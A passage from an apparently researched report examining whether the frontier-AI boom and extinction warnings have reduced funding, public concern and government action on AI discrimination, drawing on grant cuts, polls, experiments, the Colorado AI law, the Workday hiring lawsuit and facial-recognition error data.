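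Researchers have had more success in other courts. In June 2025 a federal court in California ordered the government to restore some of the grants. *Defunding DEI Hits a Legal Wall*, an analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green of a later appeal ruling in *Thakur v. Trump*, concludes that the government cannot lawfully end funding merely because a project is associated with DEI. But a project may not recover even if its grant is restored. The NSF's guidance covers what to do when a restored project has fallen far behind or its lead researcher has left the university.

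The cuts are a clear loss for fairness research, but there's little reason to blame frontier AI for them. The NSF still lists AI as a priority, so public money may be moving away from fairness and towards AI in general, but the cuts also affected work on internet censorship in China and Iran, and a project that consulted Indigenous communities about environmental change in the Arctic. Hostility to DEI and to misinformation research explains this pattern much better than a shortage of money caused by AI. That hostility has also affected government rules on discrimination, which matter to fairness work outside universities.

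We can't learn much about the damage from the 2025 publication counts. Researchers had probably begun most of that year's papers before the cancellations, and it can take years for a lost grant to reduce the number of papers published. Since Americans lead almost half of bias research, any effect should appear in the counts for 2026 and 2027.

### New money from foundations

Some charitable foundations are increasing their spending on AI's social effects. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a five-year programme by ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network. The programme covers five areas: democracy, education, culture, work and the economy, and security. Discrimination isn't a separate area, but "security" includes automated decisions about credit and lending, and "democracy"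 includes protecting people's rights.

The pledge averages $100 million a year. It includes grants from each foundation's own programmes as well as from a shared fund, so the foundations might have spent some of the money on similar work anyway. But the AI boom very likely increased the total. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, justified the programme by saying that decisions about AI were too important to leave to a handful of companies. That is a reaction to frontier AI, and the money could support fairness work that nobody would otherwise have funded.

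The first grants from the shared fund came in May 2026. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute, Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for civil rights online. In all, twelve organisations shared $8 million, and the fund set aside another $10 million for an open competition. Some of the best-known critics of frontier AI companies are therefore receiving money partly because of the AI boom.

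Even so, $8 million equals only about 13 average NSF grants of the kind the government cancelled. Most of the recipients do policy research, campaigning, journalism or public education, while the NSF mainly pays university scientists to run studies. A campaigner can use an audit to persuade a regulator to act against a biased hiring filter, but someone has to carry out the audit first. Unless the foundations also pay for that research, they could strengthen the groups that act on evidence of discrimination while fewer scientists produce it.

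## Do warnings about future AI reduce public concern about discrimination?

Foundations and legislators pay at least some attention to public concerns. If warnings of extinction made people care less about biased software, fairness work could lose money and political support without anyone deciding to cut it. The effect on public concern is the easiest part of the distraction argument to test, because researchers can show people frightening headlines and then ask what worries them.

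### Five headlines and a questionnaire

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested in 2024 whether warnings about existential risk from AI distract people from its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) describes their three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

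In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductory texts, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same tone.

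Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. In February the question was how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this might mix up two judgments, so in May they asked separately how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions. The extinction headlines had these effects:

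| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
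| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A small P-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change that large. The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would probably pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance.

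The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They didn't make present harms seem less likely, and in February they made AI seem more capable of causing those too. The only result that fits the distraction argument is the drop of 0.42 in May, plausibly because a rejected job application seems less important to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. There was no such drop in the June experiment, which was larger and in which each participant rated every statement instead of one picked at random. The unweighted average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points, less than 2% of the scale's range.

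In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was “not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems”. The data support this cautious claim, but not a much stronger one.

The ratings also average concern across present harms, so they don't show whether concern about bias in particular changed. Participants considered bias one of the most pressing of these harms, along with misinformation and job losses. But if concern about bias had fallen by 0.3 points while concern about three other harms rose by 0.1 each, the average would have stayed the same.

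### From one sitting to years of news

Participants answered right after reading, so the experiments didn't measure whether the effect fades within a week or builds up over years of similar stories. By 2024, extinction warnings had also been in the real news for a year. If those warnings had already reduced concern about bias, they would have done so in every group, including the control group, and comparing the groups wouldn't detect the change.

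Another limitation is that the headlines didn't take the place of other news. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may take the place of one about a biased hiring filter, and the concern that story would have caused is lost. Comparing people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms would come closer to measuring that loss than comparing them with people who read nothing.

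Participants can also rate every danger a 9, whereas a legislator with time for only one AI bill has to choose which danger to address. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise counts the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but treats the effects on funding, regulators' attention and institutions' agendas as open questions.

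### What happened in 2023

The public warnings about AI in spring 2023 can be used to test this outside an experiment. Between March and May, signatories of an open letter called for a pause in training frontier models, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology, and the heads of the leading AI labs signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Late that year, an AI governance analyst who leaned towards the side worried about extinction looked for signs that critics of present harms had lost ground.

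Google searches for "algorithmic bias" were about half a standard deviation higher after the warnings took off than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the warnings. But that may only mean that people were searching for everything to do with AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a related point, that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge of investment than talk of extinction is. The analyst therefore tried to separate the two influences with a model that amounts to this:

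searches for a topic = *b* × searches for extinction risk + *c* × searches for AI in general + everything else

When extinction searches rose by one standard deviation, searches for algorithmic bias rose by about 0.2 standard deviations (*b* = 0.2, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.39). The interval includes zero, so there may be no effect, but a large negative effect looks unlikely. Results for the other 13 topics were mixed. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and for Emily Bender, a linguist who criticises AI hype, rose with extinction searches. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and those for "AI ethics" by 0.1, and both intervals exclude zero.

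The model assumes that nothing in "everything else" also drives searches for extinction, which is surely false, as the analyst admitted. An article that quotes both Hinton and Gebru will lead some readers to look up each of them, and the model would count the interest in Gebru as an effect of the extinction searches. The estimate is weak evidence, though it counts against a dramatic collapse in attention to bias.

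Several critics of the extinction narrative also gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring, with sudden jumps for Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Emily Bender. They were publicly arguing about extinction at the time, so this shows that the dispute made its participants better known, but it's less clear that anyone learned more about problems such as discriminatory hiring filters.

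Grants are a better measure, because they pay for work. The Ford and MacArthur foundations were two of the main funders of groups concerned with present harms. Three of those groups' grants can be compared before and after the warnings, once each is divided by the number of years it covered:

| Funder and recipient | Grant made in 2021, per year | Grant made in 2023, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 | $443,000 |
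| Ford to the Distributed AI Research Institute | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $100,000 | $175,000 |

All three rose. Ford made its two 2023 grants in August, after that spring's warnings about future AI. MacArthur also gave the Algorithmic Justice League $500,000 over two years. On 1 November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms but gave no timetable. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so they may have made some of these decisions before the warnings. These decisions also concern a handful of well-known organisations, and a less famous group could have lost money without anyone noticing.

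The analyst looked for a parallel in environmentalism, where air pollution kills people now and climate change threatens greater harm later. Rich countries mostly brought air pollution under control before they turned to climate change, and poor countries never stopped paying attention to air pollution, so concern about climate change doesn't obviously seem to have displaced concern about air pollution. But most environmentalists accept both dangers, whereas many people who work on discrimination in AI doubt that extinction is a serious risk, which gives the two camps more reason to compete for attention.

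The analyst's last piece of evidence was Biden's executive order, which covered bias as well as catastrophic risk. All of this evidence dates from 2023, when the risk of extinction from AI had been in the headlines for a few months and the White House was sympathetic to civil rights work. Warnings about future AI were far more prominent by the autumn of 2026, so newer polls are a better guide to the present.

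### Where discrimination ranks

Fear that AI could cause human extinction is widespread, but concern about jobs has persisted. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported at the end of September that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though more were worried mainly about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous agents (33%). The following month, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, and about as many wanted it to protect workers.

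Polls from before the latest warnings suggest that worries about AI tend to rise together. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025. Over the same period, the share who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, and the share very concerned about dependence on technology rose from 45% to 50%. Each change is close to the poll's margin of error of about four points, but all three are increases. In June, 57% had little or no trust in AI to make unbiased decisions.

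None of these polls repeats a question about discrimination before and after September 2026, so they can't show whether concern about it fell. They suggest that it was never near the top of people's worries about AI. Travis M., in *What's scaring people about AI?*, asked 403 Americans in October 2025 to rate 16 worries. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. Bias and discrimination came tenth and superintelligence thirteenth, though scores in the middle ranks were close. Conservatives worried slightly less about bias than progressives did, but overall concern about AI did not differ by politics. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans late in 2025 and found that job loss was the most common fear, at 64%, then mental dependence on AI at 56% and misinformation at 52%. Criminal use and surveillance also ranked high, and people worried more about misuse than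 about AI "going rogue".

AI researchers rank their worries in a similar order. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 of them in mid-2024 to name their biggest worry. Bias (4.5%) and existential risk (3%) came well behind malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the prominence of existential risk in public debate. However, they counted worries about "alignment and control" separately, at 4%, and some of those answers might reasonably have been classed as existential risk. Only about 5% of the researchers they invited completed the survey, so the small gap between bias and existential risk doesn't mean much.

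The results are much the same when people have to choose between messages instead of being able to rate them all highly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, while those about extinction did worst overall and those about inequality and mental health were also weak. Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaigning organisations that want the public to demand rules on AI, including on its catastrophic risks, so the result went against a message many of their allies use.

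Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test a message about discrimination. The nearest theme was inequality, which appealed most to people aged 25 to 34. But they mention stories of AI bias, along with extinction, as things that can seem abstract and far from daily life. If they are right, discrimination competes for public sympathy mainly with job losses and dangers to children, and ending warnings about extinction wouldn't change that. A biased hiring filter does threaten people's jobs, and campaigners might do better to present it that way.

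Public interest in AI as a whole also seems to have grown. In a June 2025 survey by Trippenbach and colleagues' organisation, people in five countries considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment. A year later, GZERO Media (2026) reported a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in which just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. The questions and countries differ, so the size of the change is uncertain, but if people care more about AI overall, concern about one of its harms can grow without reducing concern about the others.

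### Agendas have fewer places

People can worry about both extinction and discrimination, but a meeting has limited time to discuss them. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. The fourth covered all of democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. Even ministers who cared equally about both kinds of risk would have spent most of their time on subjects related to extinction.

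The organisers said they didn't mean to play down bias or misinformation, but thought existing international talks and each country's own laws were better places to deal with them. This division of labour is sensible because an escaped AI system would be every country's problem, while a British regulator can act against a British employer's hiring filter without involving other countries. However, it protects job applicants only if domestic authorities act.

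Discrimination can also be left off an agenda when extinction is not on it either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans how AI would affect 13 areas of life, from medical research to household bills. Respondents were most pessimistic about privacy, where 69% expected a negative effect, followed by children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%). The list included neither discrimination nor human extinction.

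It is harder to say how much the British summit set back fairness work, because the government might not have held the summit, or its roundtable on rights and fairness, without the alarm over extinction. The summit set back that work only if the officials and ministers who prepared it would otherwise have spent the time on discrimination in Britain.

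## Have governments dropped AI discrimination, and why?

Britain's 2023 summit at least included one roundtable on rights and fairness. The British government also used the summit to launch a testing body, the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 it renamed this body the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute “will not focus on bias or freedom of speech”. A month later, American officials deleted fairness from an agreement with researchers. By April 2026 the Trump administration was in court to overturn a state law on discrimination by AI.

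The race to lead in frontier AI is one possible cause of any government retreat from work on AI discrimination. Another is general opposition to diversity policies, since politicians who oppose them would attack work on bias whether or not it concerned AI. Officials may also have come to think of AI safety as protection from weapons and cyberattacks, which largely excludes harms such as hiring discrimination. These causes would probably have different effects. A race would lead governments to loosen rules on catastrophic risk as well as bias, while opposition to diversity policies would also extend to ordinary civil rights law. A narrower idea of safety would lead testing bodies to stop working on bias but leave discrimination law unchanged.

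### Washington in 2025

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the American AI Safety Institute, sent the institute's research partners a new agreement in early March 2025. According to *NIST Updates Instructions for AI Research, Removing "AI Safety" Focus*, the old agreement had encouraged partners to help find and fix discrimination by gender, race, age or wealth. The new one omitted "AI fairness", "responsible AI" and "AI safety", and asked partners to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

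NIST dropped safety from the agreement as well as fairness, so concern about existential risk can't be why it dropped fairness. The stated reason combines competition with opposition to diversity policies, and we can't tell from it which mattered more. In June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Without the AI boom, though, the institute and the agreement that included fairness would probably not have existed.

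Also in March, the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and ten other technology companies. The Star's *Tech industry tried reducing AI's pervasive bias* reported that the committee was investigating past efforts to “advance equity” in AI and curb “harmful and biased outputs”. The industry had already retreated from diversity programmes for its own staff, so the investigation looks like part of a wider campaign. But the committee would have had little interest in chatbots' politics if few people used them. The subpoenas lapse when this Congress ends in January, and Democrats will then control the House.

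An order that Trump signed on 23 April had much less to do with AI. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, he directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. His stated reason was that the concept pushes employers into “racial balancing”. He would almost certainly have signed the order without the AI boom, since it covers written tests and height requirements as much as software, and conservatives had objected to disparate impact for decades before ChatGPT.

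The order doesn't mention AI, but it may do more damage to fairness work than the measures that do, because a case against a hiring filter that never refers to sex would depend on disparate impact. The EEOC's guidance on checking hiring software for disparate impact has disappeared too. But an order to federal agencies doesn't repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still sue.

In July 2025 Trump signed another order, against "woke AI". It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and it calls diversity, equity and inclusion "an existential threat to reliable AI". In December the White House budget office told agencies how to put this into contracts. The order's motive was plainly opposition to diversity policies, and the AI boom contributed only by giving agencies chatbots to buy. Supporters can point to a real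 failure, Trump's main example, in which a model changed the race or sex of historical figures in its pictures. A clumsy attempt to correct for bias can cause this.

### The campaign against state laws

Competition is much more prominent in the order Trump signed on 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that the United States was “in a race with adversaries for supremacy” and that its companies had to be free of “cumbersome regulation” to win. He also objected that fifty sets of state rules burdened start-ups and that states were forcing companies to build “ideological bias” into their models. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it found “onerous”.

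The only state law Trump named was Colorado's. Passed in 2024, it would have required companies that develop or use high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Winning the AI race probably wasn't his only motive for singling it out, because the law covered decisions such as mortgage lending and student admissions, most of which don't need a frontier model. He also said the national law he wanted should leave state child safety rules in place, though they can burden a chatbot developer at least as much. Opposition to diversity policies better explains why he singled out Colorado's law, but he may have exempted child safety rules simply because child safety is popular.

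In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI discrimination law. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) described the case as pitting developers' free speech against protection from algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department (2026) joined on xAI's side and gave two motives in one press release. One official attacked “woke DEI ideology”, and another said “America’s success in the AI race” depended on removing barriers to innovation.

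In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement under which a company that distorts its AI's answers for undisclosed ideological reasons may be deceiving its customers. The FTC argued that Colorado's law appeared to require such distortion, so federal law would override it wherever the two conflict. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the final policy would serve Trump's goal of “expanding America’s global dominance in artificial intelligence”.

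### Does preventing bias make AI less accurate?

The administration's legal case depends heavily on the claim that laws like Colorado's force AI to give false results. A law could do this if it required equal pass rates. Suppose 400 of 1,000 male applicants and 200 of 1,000 female applicants are qualified for a job, and a filter passes exactly those 600 people. To equalize the rates, the vendor might have to pass 300 of each. The filter would then reject 100 qualified men and pass 100 unqualified women, so 200 of its results would be wrong.

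The Justice Department also argues that the Constitution forbids such a law. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* quotes the department's claim that developers can prevent unequal outcomes only by using characteristics such as race and sex when they build a model. The department also objected that Colorado exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

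The biased filter described at the start is a different case, because as many women as men were qualified. Removing the penalty for career breaks could make that filter both fairer and more accurate. The vendor would need to know applicants' sex to find the fault, but not to score them. The perfect filter would probably be legal anyway, since an employer could justify its unequal results.

Attorneys general from 20 states and the District of Columbia made a related argument against the FTC's proposal. They wrote in a joint comment that AI outputs are never neutral, because developers choose the data and shape the model's behaviour (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026). Developers already stop models from helping people build weapons of mass destruction, and customers presumably expect a hiring tool to comply with the law. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the FTC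 would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech by deciding which AI answers are accurate enough.

The attorneys general also noted that the federal government had itself delayed the release of some models because those models could find security flaws. The administration was therefore willing to put security ahead of speed, but it treated a rule against discrimination as an intolerable burden.

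### Where the federal effort stands

By late November 2026 the administration still had no statute overriding state AI laws. Its main attempts to override them were an executive order, a list of recommendations to Congress and the FTC's proposed statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC, a privacy and civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel state laws. Brown's *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* (2026) reports that civil rights advocates worry the attempts could still make it harder for states to regulate discriminatory AI.

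Congress does have that power, and its bills look more like products of the AI race. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It would keep generally applicable laws and state rules for organisations that use AI, so an employer would still be responsible for its hiring filter. The bill therefore threatens state rules on frontier safety more than rules on discrimination, unless courts interpret "developer" broadly enough to protect the filter's vendor.

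Trahan has since proposed letting states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one. A Senate draft goes further than the House bill on safety. According to Stan's September report, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws.

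### Colorado changes its own law

Colorado gave up the duty of care before any court ruled on it. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, less than two months before the original was due to take effect.

Federal pressure can explain only part of this. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* reports that Polis had "reservations" when he signed the original law, and that attempts to amend it failed in both a regular and a special session in 2025, before Trump's December order. According to Byte Back (2026), critics had complained from the start about the law's breadth, its burden on businesses that adopt AI and uncertainty about how to comply. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* mentions the fear that the law would stifle innovation. Businesses make such complaints about most new regulation, but the AI boom increased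 the number of businesses with AI systems to worry about.

The new law keeps some protection. Existing state discrimination law will apply to automated decisions, in place of a separate duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, 2026). According to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, a vendor and an employer can both be liable, and a rejected applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents this as a sensible shift from regulating the technology to regulating its results.

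EPIC objects that the legislature removed important testing requirements. The annual assessments in the old law might have revealed a pattern of discrimination by the hiring filter. The filter's record of a woman's career break is accurate, so she has nothing to correct. A recruiter might reconsider her application, but nobody can see a pattern by reading one application. Without the assessments, somebody has to suspect discrimination and gather the evidence before suing.

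The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, but *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was on hold in October after xAI sued. Alarm about AI after ChatGPT probably helped pass the 2024 law. If so, the AI boom helped create the duty of care as well as remove it, and Colorado's applicants may still be slightly better protected than they would have been with neither law.

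### Britain and the European Union

The British change is a clearer example of safety being narrowed to security than anything in Washington. The government said the renamed institute would concentrate on "the most serious risks", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse. Supporters can argue that a small team of specialists should do what no other regulator can. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was worried that the government had explicitly excluded bias. The government's institute has kept its new name and remit, but the Equality Act still forbids indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact.

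Frontier AI is also the reason the British institute exists. If the institute would otherwise have done a little work on bias, its new remit displaced that work. But the institute would not exist without the frontier boom, so the boom itself may not have reduced fairness work in Britain.

The European Union hasn't dropped AI discrimination, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying rules that address it. The EU's AI Act classes software used for hiring and credit as high-risk, and from August 2026 makers of this software were due to follow rules on data quality, human oversight and record-keeping. The Commission wanted to postpone these rules to as late as December 2027. It argued that the technical standards companies need weren't ready, that many countries had been slow to appoint regulators, and that simpler rules would help European businesses compete. Digital rights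 groups called the wider package of changes, which included the delay, a serious rollback of people's rights.

Late standards could have caused the delay even without an AI boom. If the Commission had mainly wanted to help Europe's frontier developers, it would more naturally have postponed the rules on general-purpose models, but those began on schedule in August 2025. The same proposal would let more developers use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to check for bias. Pressure to keep up with American and Chinese companies probably made the delay easier to accept, but hostility to fairness work doesn't explain it.

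### What has grown

American states have taken over some of the work that federal agencies dropped. Turner Lee told Congress in *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (2025) that 38 states had enacted more than 100 AI measures that year, though these cover many subjects besides discrimination. Massachusetts obtained a $2.5 million settlement from a student lender accused of failing to guard against harm to Black, Hispanic and noncitizen applicants.

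Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). New York City can fine employers up to $1,500 a day for each violation of its law on hiring software. But a state audit in December 2025 found fault with the city's enforcement, so more laws don't necessarily lead to more fairness work.

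Equality bodies have also acted. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's system for showing job advertisements discriminated by sex, although the institute's rulings aren't binding. Even the US Justice Department still pursues some cases. In February 2026 it settled with a company whose AI-generated advertisements excluded American workers from jobs. Discrimination written openly into an advertisement is much easier to prove without disparate impact than a filter's hidden preference for unbroken employment.

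The biggest legal test of hiring software is in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that employers using its screening tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. His case now includes claims about age, race, sex and disability. In a March 2026 amendment, the plaintiffs alleged that the tools factored in employment gaps, which can be a sign of serious illness (HR Dive, 2026).

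Workday argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (Law360, 2026) reported that the AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of an advocacy group for retired people, asked to file a brief opposing Workday. Judge Rita Lin ruled against Workday in March, partly because the EEOC had long held that the law covers applicants. The EEOC's past position therefore helped preserve disparate-impact claims after Trump had told the agency to abandon them. In June, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reported another refusal to dismiss claims.

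More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In September the plaintiffs also sought a class action, which *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1340, Dayton, 2026) described as a test of whether vendors are responsible for discrimination. According to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the company replied on 10 November that employers make the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. It added that plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as at nearly 500 that hadn't. Most applicants for most jobs get rejection or silence, so this is less damaging to the plaintiffs' case than it sounds. The important question is whether older people got them more often where the feature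 was on, but the data Workday handed over don't include age.

The judge will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group, each applicant may have to sue alone, which few could afford. Mobley sued over ordinary screening tools within months of ChatGPT's release, so the AI boom did not create this dispute.

### Why declines after 2025 are hard to attribute

A company that stopped auditing for bias in 2025 may have wanted its engineers to work on frontier models. It may also have feared a subpoena, or noticed that federal agencies would no longer enforce disparate-impact rules. American technology companies came under all these pressures within a few months of one another, so we can infer little about the cause of a decline from its timing. This applies both to the seven-point fall in organisations working on fairness in the AI Index survey and to the cuts to research grants.

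Comparing companies could help separate the effect of being American from the effect of being in the frontier race. Suppose audits fell by 30% at American companies in the race and 25% at other American companies, but by 10% at European companies in the race and 5% at other European companies. Being American would then account for a fall of about 20 percentage points, and being in the race for about 5. In practice, Europe has very few frontier developers to compare, and European companies that sell in the United States also face some of the American pressure.

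The political causes aren't fully separate from the frontier AI boom. Musk led the government's cost-cutting campaign, which reached NIST, while running a frontier AI company that later sued to stop Colorado's law. Governments also care about the politics of chatbots partly because the boom has made chatbots important. Even a cut that officials justify entirely by their opposition to diversity policies may therefore be partly due to frontier AI. Evidence from before 2025, such as the recording in which John Montgomery explained why Microsoft was moving its ethics staff, is much easier to interpret than a larger decline measured afterwards.

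## Do more capable AI systems discriminate less?

A cut in fairness work would matter less if better technology got rid of bias anyway. Better technology may reduce some kinds of bias but not others. A face recognition system that mistakes one Black woman for another is making an error, and a better system should make that error less often. But a hiring filter trained on the choices of biased recruiters discriminates because it predicts those choices well, so a more capable version could reproduce the bias more exactly.

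Facial analysis is a good test of the hopeful view that more capable systems discriminate less, because researchers have measured its errors by group since 2018 and it has improved a great deal in that time. Language models are harder to judge, because their biases can be subtle and the common tests cover only some of them.

### Facial analysis since 2018

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They sorted the faces by skin type, using a scale from dermatology, and found that the programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. They also found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two standard collections of test photographs, which is likely why developers had missed the problem. A program that got 1% of lighter faces and 30% of darker faces wrong would still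 score 95% on the second collection.

In August 2018 Buolamwini and Deborah Raji retested the companies from *Gender Shades* and tested two others, publishing the results in 2019. The companies audited earlier had sharply reduced their errors on darker-skinned women, while the other two still made many. All of them could draw on the same general advances in image recognition, so the difference suggests that public embarrassment helped. The evidence is inconclusive, though, because the first audit hadn't covered the other two, which might also have improved from a worse start.

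Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran a much larger test for NIST, the American standards institute, published as *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. They tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people. Face recognition algorithms judge whether two photographs show the same person. They complained that people had condemned face recognition on the basis of studies such as *Gender Shades*, which tested programs that guess a person's sex and work differently.

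Face recognition also had large gaps between groups. The rate of false positives, where an algorithm matches two different people, often varied by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In good-quality photographs, this rate was highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. It was also higher for women than for men. The rate of false negatives, where an algorithm fails to match two photographs of the same person, usually varied by a factor of less than three.

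Grother and colleagues could detect no gap in false positives for some highly accurate search algorithms, which supports the view that more capable systems discriminate less. But a number of algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, the reverse of the usual pattern. This suggests that the choice of training photographs matters as well as general capability. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page that tracks later tests, also lists under-representation in training data as a possible cause of the gaps. If so, closing a gap requires a developer to notice it and collect more photographs of the under-represented group, which is fairness work.

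The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* replied that huge ratios can conceal tiny error rates. On American police mugshots, only four of 116 algorithms wrongly matched more than 1% of pairs in any group. That is a fair point about unlocking a phone, where the software compares two faces, but it is much less reassuring for a search of a large database. NIST's page reports results with each algorithm set to make about three false matches in 100,000 comparisons. At that rate, comparing one face with 19 million others would produce about 570 false matches. Police would use a stricter setting, but a group with a higher false match rate would still account for more of the wrong suspects.

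In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that different developers had moved to the top of NIST's rankings, but differences between groups persisted.

### A near-perfect system with a large gap

British police use facial recognition to compare pictures of unknown suspects, for example from CCTV, with about 19 million custody photographs. They run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software improved in 2021, and Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Home Office tests the following year found seven times as many correct matches as before. But the tests still found more false positives among women than men, and differences between racial groups.

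The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured these gaps. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and mixed their pictures with roughly 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database, so by that measure it was almost perfect for every group.

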